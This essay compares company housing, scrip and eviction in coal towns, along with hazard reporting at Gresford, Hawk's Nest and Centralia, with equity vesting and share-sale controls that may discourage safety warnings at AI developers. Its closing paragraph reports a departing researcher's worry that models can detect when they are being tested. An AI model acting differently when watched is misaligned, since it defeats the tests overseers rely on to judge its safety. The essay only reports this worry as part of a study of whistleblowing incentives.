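In 1906 the House of Lords ruled in *Williams* that an employer had illegally deducted a debt from a worker's wages. Jacob Williams, a Welsh collier, had missed work, and magistrates had ordered him to pay his employer 30 shillings in three instalments. The company took the first ten shillings out of his pay. Williams owed the money, but the 1831 Act did not list this deduction among those it permitted. Lord Atkinson defended the strict rule because without it an employer could investigate his own claim against a worker in his own office, "deciding in his own favour". A company that cancels a former employee's vested equity over a breach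 that it alone has judged is acting much like that employer, though the Truck Acts protected wages and never applied to shares.

The *Wages Act 1986* repealed the Truck Acts in Britain, and the Republic of Ireland repealed them in 1991. Workers in Britain lost the right to insist on being paid in coin, a right that had become an obstacle to paying wages into bank accounts. The new Act allowed an employer to make deductions that the worker's contract authorised or that the worker had agreed to in writing beforehand, so protection against most deductions now depended largely on what the worker had signed. Workers could challenge unauthorised deductions at an industrial tribunal.

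## Company housing, stores and eviction in mining towns

American coal companies ran stores much like those in Lanarkshire, and many also owned the houses around their mines. Magnusson (1920), in *Housing by Employers in the United States*, surveyed 213 mining and manufacturing companies that provided housing and found that they housed about a third of their 467,000 workers. The share was 80 per cent in the soft-coal mines of Alabama, Tennessee and Kentucky, and 56 per cent in those of Pennsylvania and West Virginia. It was only 23 per cent in Pennsylvania's anthracite (hard coal) region, probably because it had more established towns nearby.

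### A lease that ended with the job

Few of these employers gave their tenants a written lease. Without one, a worker was usually a tenant at will, so the owner could end the tenancy at any time with only the notice that state law required. Magnusson cites *Hackett v. Marmet Co.*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that a company did not have to give even that notice if both sides understood that the worker had the house only while the job lasted.

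Written leases gave little more protection. Of the 57 that Magnusson collected, eight required no notice, 18 required five days or less, 15 required six to ten days, and only six required more. The other ten did not specify a period. About half of the leases also tied the tenancy to the job, which made the notice period almost meaningless for a dismissed worker.

Five of the leases let the company, which owned the roads as well as the houses, stop anyone except the tenant's family from crossing its land. Under one of them, it could remove anyone it found objectionable from the streets, even if a tenant had invited them. A union organiser could therefore be trespassing on his way to visit a miner who wanted to see him. Another lease required the tenant to leave within five days if a strike stopped work. Only a minority of leases had such terms, but a company could keep people out without them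 because the town was private property. Owners often put up notices warning that anyone who entered was a trespasser.

Magnusson observed that tenants were often reluctant even to ask for repairs, particularly when jobs were scarce, because the landlord could evict them. This was an official's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that the threat of eviction discouraged even requests that challenged an employer much less than a strike would. Companies also took loyalty into account when choosing tenants. One refused to house Russian Finns because it considered them inclined to socialism.

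### The Jeddo evictions

The anthracite strike of 1902 lasted from May to October, when the miners' union and the largest coal companies agreed to let a presidential commission settle their dispute. G. B. Markle & Co., which ran mines at Jeddo, Pennsylvania, was not part of that agreement. Its managing partner, John Markle, described what happened next in a sworn statement included in the Anthracite Coal Strike Commission's *Report to the President on the Anthracite Coal Strike* (1903).

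On 22 October the firm announced that anyone who wanted work should apply at its office, where each man had to promise to accept the commission's decision, but the men wanted to return to work as a group. Two days later Markle told their representatives that he would never rehire certain people and that the rest had to leave the company's houses if they refused his terms, saying "you can't remain here and not work."

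The company gave twelve men notice to leave on 27 October. Its lease required six days' notice, and the company waited ten. By signing the lease, a tenant had also authorised a lawyer to concede the company's claim in court on his behalf, so the company did not have to prove it had a good reason to evict him. The company obtained its judgment on 5 November, and the sheriff arrived the next day.

One of the twelve was Paul Dunleavy, the treasurer of the local union, who shared four rooms with his wife, their seven children and his wife's parents. The *Scranton Tribune* reported his testimony to the commission in *Their Statements Go Unchallenged* (1902). Dunleavy said he told the sheriff that his father-in-law was ill in bed, and asked to stay until the next day. The sheriff left, soon returned, and gave him five minutes. Deputies carried the furniture into the street. A neighbour took in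 the old couple, and the rest of the family went to friends.

Markle confirmed that the sheriff had come to the office to ask for a delay. The firm's lawyer advised against granting one because he thought the families wanted time to get an injunction. Markle swore that nobody had mentioned illness. He and Dunleavy could both have been telling the truth, if the sheriff did not pass on the reason.

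They disagreed more seriously about why the firm had chosen these twelve. Markle said he was punishing threats against men who had wanted to work, not union membership. He also called the tenants "dangerous to the discipline of the men". When the union's district president asked about a hearing, the superintendent replied that he believed Markle's decision was final, so nobody tested the accusations before the evictions.

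Charles Helferty, the president of the local union, testified that every man on the standing grievance committee had lost his house. Markle's documents partly support him. In April the firm had written to eight named members of a grievance committee, rejecting their complaints about dismissals and pay deductions for badly loaded coal. Only three of the eight, including Helferty and Dunleavy, were among the twelve men it evicted, although the committee's membership may have changed by the autumn.

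Some accounts of the evictions were exaggerated. Henry Coll, a miner badly injured in accidents, testified that his sick wife had died after they lost their house. We Never Forget's *Testimony of Miners, Wives and Children, of Pennsylvania Anthracite* reprints a newspaper story that blamed her death on exposure and claimed that the family had been turned out "at a moment's notice". But Coll had been given ten days' notice, and according to Markle his wife lived about another month. The eviction may still have contributed to her death.

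Miners who could afford their own homes had the least to fear from eviction. Frank Ray, a thirteenth man on Markle's list, lost his job but kept his home because he owned it. He was also one of the best-paid miners at Jeddo, earning $1,735 in 1901, compared with Coll's $492.

Two widows from Jeddo, whose husbands had died in the same accident, told the commission that the firm had offered them six months' free rent and coal if they promised not to sue. They said that when they refused, the firm deducted rent, coal and their husbands' old debts from their young sons' wages. Markle replied that one of the husbands had owed nothing, and that his widow had never had to pay for her house or coal. If the women were right about the offer, the firm was trying to use housing and coal to get a promise not to sue from people who needed somewhere to live. Companies today make a similar exchange when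 they offer severance pay to departing employees who sign away their right to sue.

### Did operators prefer married men?

Dunleavy had to find beds for ten other people, while a single man in a boarding house had only himself to move. The West Virginia Mine Wars Museum's *Background on Coal Camp Life* states that mine owners preferred to hire married men because the threat of eviction weighed more heavily on them and made them easier to control. The museum does not cite a source for this claim.

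Owners had other reasons to want families. Southern cotton mills generally required each household to supply one worker for each room of its house, according to Magnusson, and a mining company in West Virginia paid its tenants a bonus for each boarder they took in. A hiring record full of married men would therefore not show why the company chose them. A letter from an owner explaining the preference would be much better evidence.

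### American scrip and the law

Scrip was normally an advance on wages. A miner who needed groceries before payday could draw tokens or coupons against what he had already earned, and he received the rest in cash on payday. Miners who wanted cash sooner could sell their scrip at a loss, though most companies forbade this. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, cites a federal inquiry which found that saloons, shopkeepers and other buyers in West Virginia were paying 65 to 85 per cent of face value for scrip in 1908. Fishback points out that the discount does not show how much the company store overcharged, since miners often wanted the money for things the store did not sell.

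State legislatures tried to ban or restrict scrip, but judges sometimes stopped them. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1881 that required mines and factories to pay wages at regular intervals and in lawful money. *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (2013) describes the case that ended it, *Godcharles v. Wigeman*, in which a worker named Wigeman sued an ironworks for $87.67 in unpaid wages. The ironworks had cut its rate from $4 to $3.60 a ton while still paying largely in store orders. The state's supreme court struck down the law in 1886, holding that the legislature could not dictate the terms on which competent adults agreed to work. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, had made such agreements void in 1831, even if the worker had consented.

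The United States Supreme Court was more willing to allow regulation. In *Knoxville Iron Co. v. Harbison* (1901) it upheld a Tennessee law requiring employers who paid in store orders to redeem them in cash. Harbison was a dealer who had bought orders from the company's workers. The law left scrip legal but removed the restriction that made it worth less than money.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 introduced a national minimum wage that employers could not pay in scrip, but they could count the reasonable cost of housing they provided toward it. The Act did not give workers any right to keep a company house after losing their jobs.

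### Fishback's evidence on prices, debt and rent

Fishback tested the popular belief that company stores overcharged miners and kept them in debt. He used the United States Coal Commission's 1922 survey, reports by federal investigators who had visited the coalfields more than a decade earlier, and the accounts of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, which employed about 1,400 men in Virginia in 1915. He compared prices at company stores with those at independent shops, checked whether mines whose stores charged more also paid higher wages, and examined how much of their pay miners had left after deductions.

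Food cost 4.2 per cent more in company stores than in independent ones in southern West Virginia. Boyd notes that the gap in Alabama was 7 per cent. Fishback regarded 4.2 per cent as the largest premium a store could charge for being close to the miners' homes, and thought that higher wages partly made up for it. Transport accounted for some of the price differences between places. For example, flour cost more in the New River district than in the city of Charleston, but about half of the difference was the cost of transporting it there.

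The overcharge was small relative to a miner's income. Food made up about 45 per cent of the family budget in southern West Virginia, so a 4.2 per cent overcharge would have cost a miner a little under 2 per cent of his total spending, or about one week's pay a year.

Fishback also found little lasting debt. Companies seldom let a miner owe them money for more than two weeks, and most miners had no more than 60 per cent of their pay deducted, so they would usually have received at least 40 per cent in cash. The West Virginia Division of Culture and History cites similar evidence from a Virginia mining company, where customers' outstanding debts averaged 2 per cent of store sales between 1910 and 1947. That company may well have been Stonega, in which case this is not independent confirmation.

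Debt may have been a greater problem in earlier decades. A form from the 1880s, *Contract Between a Miner and a Store*, let a store in the anthracite district collect what a miner owed from his current employer or from "any other party employing me". A miner who signed it could not escape the debt by changing jobs.

Fishback (1992) studied coal companies as landlords in *The economics of company housing*. He concluded that they charged about the same rent as landlords in many cities, or less, and that their houses earned about the same return as other investments. Bet On It's *Unfettered* quotes these conclusions from an article he wrote in 1998. Wages also seem to have adjusted to living conditions. Companies that provided exceptionally good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 per cent less, according to Boyd's summary.

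Competition for workers could explain all of these results, because a mine with an expensive store would have had to pay more to attract miners. Fishback found that miners moved often. In 1921 the number who left a mine's payroll for more than a month equalled about 115 per cent of the average workforce, almost the same rate as in manufacturing firms with fewer than 1,000 workers before the First World War. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because several people may leave the same job in a year. It also includes dismissals and layoffs, so it overstates how many left by choice. Choice is clearer in the Stonega records, where between 16 and 37 per cent of the recruits the company brought to its mines left without doing any work, often for other mines.

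The evidence on prices has gaps. The best of it dates from 1922, when, according to Boyd, most companies had already stopped requiring miners to use their stores. *Contested Meanings of Freedom* reports that in about 1880 Pennsylvania's Bureau of Industrial Statistics found prices nearly 17 per cent higher in company stores than elsewhere. A study of grocery prices would also miss the markup on blasting powder, which miners had to buy themselves. Boyd cites a 1913 article that put the average markup on powder at 62 per cent. Markle's firm cut its price from $2.70 to $1.50 a keg after a strike in 1900, which suggests that the earlier price had been far above cost.

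Some miners objected to being told where to shop, whatever the prices were. In Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have* (2024), the economist William Boal describes "tremendous resentment" of the pressure to use company stores. Many union contracts had a clause letting workers shop wherever they liked.

### Why companies owned the houses

Fishback argued that an independent landlord near an isolated mine would have faced no competition and could have charged very high rents, so the mine would have had to raise wages to attract workers. By owning the houses, the company avoided this and did not have to negotiate with a landlord. The economist Alex Tabarrok relies on this argument in *In Defense of the Company Town* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) and concludes that company towns restrained monopoly power.

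Miners also had good reasons to rent. A house beside a single mine would lose much of its value if the mine closed, and an owner who could not sell it would find it harder to take a job elsewhere. Frank Ray kept his home in 1902, but it was near mines whose owner had vowed never to employ him again.

Fishback supported his explanation with evidence on when and where company towns developed. They were concentrated in places with little farming, small existing settlements and rapidly growing mines. Strikes were common throughout the coalfields, so if companies had built houses mainly to keep out unions, they should have built them everywhere. This is good evidence that isolation was the main reason for building company towns, but it does not show how companies used the houses once they owned them.

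Fishback also described a motive related to strikes. If strikers stayed in their houses, the company had nowhere to house their replacements. Owning the houses let it evict the strikers. Markle made the same complaint when he compared the Jeddo men to a dog in the manger, which cannot eat the hay but keeps other animals from it.

### Fair prices and the threat of eviction

Labour historians have pointed out, in reply to economists, that whether companies overcharged miners is a separate question from whether they could punish them. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *No, Company Towns Did Not Represent the Beneficence of Coal Companies*, a reply to Tabarrok, accepts that an independent shop in a remote place might have charged as much as the company store, and that some companies treated their workers well. But it argues that prices are beside the point if the company can evict a family for striking,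 and that Tabarrok passed over this power too quickly.

A low rent can make eviction a stronger threat. If a company charged $8 a month for a house that would cost $12 elsewhere, an evicted tenant would have to pay $4 a month more for a similar one. Similarly, an AI developer that grants its staff more equity treats them more generously, but also gives them more to lose if it can cancel the grant. Fair or generous treatment therefore does not show that people feel free to complain in either case.

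Fishback's evidence on mobility is harder for the labour historians to answer, because it concerns punishment as well as prices. If another mine nearby would offer a dismissed man a job and a similar house, eviction cost him little more than the move. This may have been roughly true for many young, single miners in good years. The invented miner described earlier would have lost the equivalent of eight weeks' pay with his house, but a young, single miner in a good year could have lost only one or two.

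High turnover is less informative about people in Dunleavy's position. A miner who planned to leave could first find another house and wait for a sick relative to recover, but an evicted miner had to move when the company told him to, perhaps while his neighbours were also looking for houses. If he had a reputation as a troublemaker, other employers might not hire him. An average turnover rate combines miners who chose to leave with those the company forced out, and it doesn't show how many stayed and kept quiet.

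Fishback's findings also apply only to coal. His explanation for company housing does not fit Pullman, which a maker of railway carriages built near Chicago, because the town was not isolated. The Social Welfare History Project's *Company Towns 1890s to 1935* reports that after the panic of 1893 the company cut wages by an average of about 25 per cent but did not lower its rents, which were already about 25 per cent above the normal level for the area. The company seems to have both overcharged its tenants and held the threat of eviction over them, but the workers still organised and went on strike in 1894.

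Evictions often failed to end strikes. ExplorePAHistory's *Coal miners evicted from company-owned housing, northeast Pennsylvania, 1902* concludes that the evictions strengthened the strikers' resolve. In West Virginia, evicted families sometimes lived in tents for months. Miners in southern Colorado also moved into tents after Colorado Fuel & Iron and other companies evicted them in 1913. They were still on strike the following April, when state militia and company guards attacked and burned their camp at Ludlow, killing about twenty people, most of them women and children.

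These families had each other's support and a union that could supply tents and food. A miner who complained alone and lost his house for it would have had much less help.

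## Reporting hazards where the employer held the houses and jobs

Historians of company towns have written mostly about wages and unions, and much less about whether workers who depended on an employer for a job or a home kept quiet about danger. Some evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, where investigators asked who had known of the hazard and why nobody had stopped the work.

### Gresford, 1934

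Early on 22 September 1934, an explosion in the Dennis section of Gresford Colliery, in North Wales, killed about 265 men. The section stayed sealed with most of the bodies inside, so nobody could establish the cause. Sir Henry Walker, the Chief Inspector of Mines, led an inquiry that heard 189 witnesses. Hansard (1937) records the Commons debate on his report.

Many of the men had known about the gas. They told the inquiry that it put out their lamps and that they had quarrelled with officials who fired explosive charges near it. Some gave this evidence reluctantly. Joseph Owens, a workman whom the company called as a witness, said that the ventilation was good, but then mentioned that he had once asked for an electric lamp because the flame lamps would not light. Someone in the room shouted at him to tell the truth, and he admitted that there had been gas. David Grenfell, a Labour MP and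 former miner who sat through the inquiry, reminded the Commons that such men were describing a mine where they hoped to work again.

Many miners said they had not complained earlier because they feared losing their jobs or being victimised by the deputies, the officials responsible for safety in each district of the mine. Others thought complaining was useless, and one said talking to a deputy was like talking to a pit prop.

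A miner on the night shift had almost nobody else to tell about a hazard. According to the Northern Mine Research Society's *Gresford Colliery Explosion*, the manager could not remember when he had last been underground at night, and the under-manager of the Dennis section normally worked days. Deputies also had jobs to protect. Gordon Macdonald, a Labour MP from Lancashire, said he could name deputies in Lancashire who had been dismissed because the time they spent on their legal duties reduced output.

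Even the managers may have been afraid to report hazards. Walker suggested that the manager or under-manager had not told the inspectors about defects because the owners might have thought it disloyal. He wanted an arrangement that would let managers "retain their posts" and still keep their mines safe.

The government's inspectors received no complaints about any pit in North Wales in 1934. A junior inspector tested for gas in one of the worst districts that March and found none. He returned to the colliery five times before the explosion, but nobody told him that conditions were deteriorating. Reporting a hazard should have been fairly safe, because the inspectors investigated anonymous complaints. Miners may have doubted that the inspectors would act, or that they themselves would stay anonymous when few men worked at any one coal face. Even after the explosion, the inspectors received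 only two complaints from the whole area in 1935 and one in 1936.

Fear was only one reason for the silence. Walker concluded that the workmen were "just as keen to get shots fired speedily" as the men firing them. They also worked illegally long hours, apparently by tacit agreement with management. If their earnings depended on output, as was common in coal mining, stricter safety would have cost them money even if the company made no threats.

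Some of the evidence about fear also came from people with a reason to emphasise it. Miners who had said nothing before the explosion needed to explain why. The company's lawyer also showed that some of their testimony about the treatment of coal dust was exaggerated or untrue. Walker headed the inspectorate, and a frightened workforce helped to explain why his inspectors had heard nothing. But the fear was plausible. Macdonald said managers rarely dismissed a man as soon as he reported gas, but waited and found another reason. He said he had known men lose their jobs six months after making a report.

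Under section 16 of the mines Act, workers could already appoint and pay two experienced miners to inspect the mine once a month. Walker recommended that they use this right. Grenfell pointed out that they could not do so without a union to choose and pay the inspectors, and the union was weak in North Wales. Even Osbert Peake, a coal owner and MP, regretted the union's weakness and thought that conditions were generally fairly good where unions were strong.

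In Durham, where the union was strong, branch meetings began with complaints about danger. According to Joshua Ritson, a Durham MP, a deputation went to the manager the next day and called in the union's own inspector if the manager's answer did not satisfy them. Because the complaint came from the whole branch, a man who had first noticed gas was less exposed to retaliation.

Fear of losing their jobs explains the miners' silence at Gresford better than fear of losing their homes does. Grenfell and Macdonald talked about employment and dismissal, not eviction. Miners could leave, and some who objected to the conditions did, but others took their places. George Griffiths, an MP who had worked in the coalfield as a young man, told the Commons about a former schoolmate who set off for his last shift of the week predicting that they would all be "blown to hell". The schoolmate died in the explosion.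 Griffiths thought that such men kept working because they could not afford to stop.

The inspectors also share the blame. They visited Gresford more than once a month on average, but Grenfell said many of these visits were only to the scene of an accident. A more thorough inspection might have found the gas without any miner having to report it.

### Hawk's Nest, 1930s

In the early 1930s the contractor Rinehart & Dennis drilled a water tunnel nearly four miles long at Hawk's Nest, West Virginia, for a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide. The rock was mostly silica, and breathing its dust causes silicosis, an incurable and often fatal lung disease.

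Nobody knows how many men died. A congressman who had investigated the tunnel put the number at 250 to 300 in 1936, when some of the sick were still alive. *At Hawks Nest, hundreds of sickened workers died* (Pittsburgh Union Progress, 2025) gives later estimates of 700 to 1,500, out of about 3,000 workers.

The Congressional Record's *House of Representatives Subcommittee Report* (1936) states that the federal Bureau of Mines had been publishing warnings about silicosis for more than 20 years, so the contractor knew of the risk or should have known. Wet drilling would have kept down the dust, but the contractor did most of the drilling dry because dry drilling took about a third of the time. The contractor gave the men no respirators, and the dust was so thick that they could not see an electric light ten feet away.

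The workers could see the dust but probably did not know what it would do to them. Glenn Griswold, who chaired the subcommittee, told the House that the labourers most at risk of silicosis knew nothing about it. A man could have the disease for months without realising. Company doctors called it "tunnelitis", a name that did not indicate the cause. According to Pittsburgh Union Progress, relatives who asked after men who had died were told that the men had moved on, possibly to jobs in other states.

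The workers knew the contractor was hiding something. Witnesses testified that buzzers sounded when inspectors were coming and that the men stopped dry drilling until the inspectors had gone. Any of these men could have told an inspector, but he would have risked losing his job in the worst years of the Depression. The subcommittee blamed "the stark fear of hunger" for the men's willingness to work in such conditions.

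Many of the workers also depended on the contractor for shelter. HeinOnline's *Hawks Nest* (2024) describes a largely Black workforce living in overcrowded, unfurnished shacks. Black workers received scrip, which they could cash only at the company's commissary, for a fee. Wikipedia's *Hawks Nest Tunnel disaster* states that many men who fell ill were driven out of the camps. If so, a worker had good reason to hide his symptoms, because he could lose his job and his housing by admitting them. The article also reports testimony that armed guards forced Black workers into the tunnel, which would be coercion, not just dependence. The subcommittee's report does not mention housing.

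Ignorance of the hazard explains the workers' silence better than housing does, although poverty probably kept many of them in the tunnel. Scores of lawsuits over the tunnel were settled out of court, according to a press report reproduced by the West Virginia Division of Culture and History, so people were willing to accuse the companies once they understood what had happened. But by then many no longer had a job there to lose. The engineers and company doctors were better able to recognise the hazard and warn of it, but they too worked for the companies.

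This makes Hawk's Nest a poor parallel for safety researchers at AI developers, who are often the first to discover a hazard. It would be a closer parallel for employees whose company had withheld its safety test results from them.

### Centralia, 1947

Miners at the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois reported the danger of a coal dust explosion. In March 1946 the governor of Illinois, Dwight Green, received a letter from their union branch that read, "This is a plea to you, to please save our lives". The miners asked him to have the state's Department of Mines and Minerals enforce the law at the mine before it had a dust explosion like recent ones in Kentucky and West Virginia, according to Illinois Times. On 25 March 1947 coal dust exploded there and killed 111 men. Three of the four men who had signed the letter were among the dead, according to The History Guy's *The 1947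 Centralia Mine Explosion*.

The authorities had their own inspectors' findings and did not have to rely on the miners for information. Driscoll Scanlan, a state inspector, had repeatedly urged that the mine be rock-dusted, a slow and expensive process of spreading powdered stone to stop coal dust from igniting. Federal inspectors visited twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time just days before it, and found serious violations both times. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) reports that the company paid small fines because they cost less than making the mine safe.

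Responsibility was divided between the state and federal governments. The federal government had taken control of many coal mines during a 1946 strike, and Interior Secretary Julius Krug was also the federal coal mines administrator. John L. Lewis, the president of the miners' union, drew attention to an inspector's report filed the previous November when he testified to Congress after the disaster (Past Daily, *John L. Lewis*).

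The men who signed the letter could have lost their jobs, but they had a union to support them. They probably had less reason to fear losing their homes, because company towns were uncommon in most of the Midwest. Their willingness to speak fits the argument that independence from an employer makes disclosure easier. It is only one case, though, and the union may have mattered more than who owned the houses.

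Official inaction best explains the outcome. Stronger protection against dismissal would not have helped the men, because they had already told the governor, and the government's own inspectors had given the same warnings.

### How thin the evidence on housing is

None of these accounts identifies a worker who kept quiet about a danger for fear of losing his house. The evidence is strongest for fear of dismissal at Gresford. At Hawk's Nest, the workers' housing was bad and many depended on the contractor, but it is unclear how much this affected what they reported. American tenants' reluctance to ask for repairs and the strike evictions at Jeddo show that employers could use housing to discourage complaints, but neither is evidence about hazard reports.

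The evidence may be thin partly because a miner who decided not to report gas had no reason to write down why, and investigators of an explosion would ask about ventilation before they asked about leases. Tied housing may therefore have suppressed more warnings than the records show. But this is not an established fact, and it would be wrong to use it to predict how employees of AI developers will behave.

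The Gresford miners feared losing future wages, not wages they had already earned. Their case therefore applies most directly to unvested equity, which an employee also loses on dismissal, and has little relevance to clawbacks.

### The right to an inspection and the ban on retaliation

American miners gained much stronger rights after later disasters. Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The Act let a miners' representative demand an immediate inspection by giving written notice of a suspected violation or an imminent danger. If the representative asked, officials had to leave the miners' names out of the copy they gave the mine operator.

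Under this procedure, the government had to send an inspector as soon as possible. Governor Green had no such obligation when he received the letter from Centralia. The inspector could also order miners out of a dangerous area, whereas the fines at Centralia had let the company keep working.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 extended these rights beyond coal. It allowed an individual miner to request an inspection at a mine without a workers' representative, so miners no longer needed a union to request one, as they had at Gresford. Officials now had to withhold names even if no one asked them to. The Act also made it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection, as the buzzers at Hawk's Nest had done.

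Both Acts banned retaliation. The 1969 Act prohibited an operator from dismissing miners, or discriminating against them in any other way, for reporting a danger to the government. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that this protection could also cover a complaint to a foreman, and Congress explicitly protected complaints to the operator in the 1977 Act. That Act also protects job applicants, so a mine may not refuse to hire someone because of an earlier safety complaint. Its ban on discrimination "in any manner" seems broad enough to include eviction from a company house.

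A miner who suffers retaliation has 60 days to complain to the Department of Labor. Unless the department finds the complaint frivolous, it can ask for an order returning the miner to work while the case continues. In the model set out earlier, such an order reduces J, the pay a worker loses while out of a job. It does not solve the problem Macdonald described, because an employer can still wait several months and then give a different reason for dismissing the miner.

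Legal protection has not always overcome workers' fear of losing their jobs if they report hazards. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Federal investigators concluded that managers had told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. Despite the mine's long record of violations, nobody there had made a whistleblower complaint in the four years before the explosion.

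## Vesting and control over share sales at AI developers

Employees who lose their jobs at an AI developer usually also lose their unvested equity, so they may keep quiet about safety concerns even if nobody threatens to take it.

An equity grant goes through several stages before it becomes money, and the company makes decisions at each of them.

| Stage | What the company decides | What the employee can lose |
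|---|---|---|
| Grant | The size of the grant and the vesting schedule | Other job offers turned down to accept it |
| First vesting date | How long the wait is, and whether to keep the employee until then | The whole grant |
| Later vesting | Whether to keep the employee, and whether to grant more | The unvested part, and any further grants |
| Tender offer or listing | When it happens, who may sell and how much | The chance to sell, or some of the value if the price falls first |
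| Sale | Any limits on dates that still apply | Nothing on the shares sold |

### The wait for the first shares

Technology companies have usually made new staff wait 12 months for their first shares. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025 and ended the wait that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, made a similar change in the summer of 2025. At Anthropic the wait was six months in 2026, according to a researcher who left that September.

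Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. OpenAI was probably thinking of ambitious projects rather than safety warnings, and it was also competing for staff. But its managers evidently believed that waiting for equity made people cautious. The same caution might also stop an engineer from objecting to a dangerous idea.

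Ending the wait before vesting begins removes only part of the pressure. If the 4,000-share grant in the earlier example vested monthly from the first day, an employee dismissed after 11 months would keep about 917 shares instead of none, but still lose the other 3,083.

An employee's total of unvested shares may not fall much over time, because many technology companies make further grants to people they want to keep. An employee who starts with 4,000 unvested shares might have 2,000 left after two years, but a new grant of 2,000 would bring the total back to 4,000. A manager who dislikes a complaint can recommend a smaller grant without dismissing the employee, who may never learn why it was smaller.

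Employees who leave a private company with vested options may also need a lot of cash to convert them into shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives $2.91 as the average price at which Anthropic's staff could convert an option into a share. Someone leaving with 100,000 vested options at that price would have needed $291,000 to convert them all, before any tax, and might then have had to wait for a chance to sell the shares.

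### Selling private shares

OpenAI's staff now start earning equity immediately, but they may have to wait much longer to sell it. The October 2025 tender offer was open only to people who had held their shares for two years. If OpenAI applied the same rule again, an engineer who joined in December 2025 could not sell any shares until about the end of 2027, unless the company went public first. Particle.news' *OpenAI Scraps Vesting Cliff for New Hires to Retain AI Talent* reports that the company's stock pay was projected to total about $6 billion in 2025.

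Private shares are like scrip in that the issuer controls when and where the holder can turn them into money. Miners could often bypass the company by selling scrip at a discount. Holders of private shares usually find this harder, because a buyer needs the company to recognise the transfer.

This control can delay a warning even if the company threatens no one. A researcher with $3 million of vested shares but little cash might expect a tender offer in the spring. If it is at all unclear whether the company lets its critics take part, the researcher's safest course is to sell first and speak afterward. The warning will do little good if the company has already released the dangerous model by then.

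### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock exchange listing. While preparing to list, it considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Lock-ups typically last about 180 days.

On the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, staff could sell 10 per cent of locked-up stock, or as many as 315 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the limit applied to the combined holdings of a group that also included former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. According to MarketWatch, employees and investors can sell further blocks of 303 million shares on 15 December and 5 January,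 and of 353 million on 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion shares can be sold after the company publishes its annual results, and the rest at intervals over the next year.

The seven founders could sell earlier. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself, at $83 a share, a price fixed hours before the public could trade. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $81.91 on 24 November. If an employee with 10,000 vested shares had sold 1,000 on the first day, the other 9,000 would have lost about $137,000 in value between those two closes.

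A lock-up gives employees little reason to stay or keep quiet. Anthropic's covers former employees as well as current ones, so resigning does not delay when someone can sell vested shares. Once it ends, the company cannot stop a critic from selling them on Nasdaq, though it might be able to leave one out of a tender offer. Unvested shares give employees more reason to stay or keep quiet. In Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model wording for listing documents, employees' shares remain subject to vesting even after the company registers them for sale.

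Listing also creates a difficulty for people who know about a hazard. Insider trading law generally forbids them to sell shares while they know something important that the company has not made public, so an employee who discovers a serious hidden defect may be unable to sell before disclosing it.

A preset selling plan would reduce this problem. The shareholder sets the dates, amounts and prices in advance, and the sales can go ahead whatever they later learn. AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* summarises a press report that Anthropic was considering such plans for all its staff, although companies normally use them only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. It was not known whether Anthropic had made a final decision.

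### Where shares differ from scrip

Shares can gain a lot of value, whereas a miner's scrip could at best keep its face value. An Anthropic option with the average exercise price of $2.91 was worth about $80 when the company sold its shares at $83.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the value of the options and restricted stock units by the company's roughly 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million. This overstates what a typical employee has, because it does not subtract the price of exercising the options, and some of the equity may be unvested or belong to people who have left. The distribution is also very uneven. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, including 600 early employees with more than $100 million, which would leave nearly half of the staff with $10 million or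 less.

AI developers also pay cash salaries, which cover everyday costs while staff wait to sell their shares. The restriction on sales matters more for larger expenses, such as living costs during several months without a job or legal fees in a dispute with the company.

Some shares also carry votes. Anthropic created a class of stock for its employees that has no financial value but lets them vote on a limited set of matters. Scrip gave miners no say in the company. However, having one vote among thousands does little to help an employee who is trying to report a hazard.

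These differences make the researcher much better off than the miner, but the growth in equity's value can also make leaving harder. Researchers may stay because their equity might be worth 28 times as much in a few years, a reason that miners paid in scrip did not have.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

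Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Coxon argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

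He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also worried that models had become harder to monitor because they could detect when researchers were testing them.

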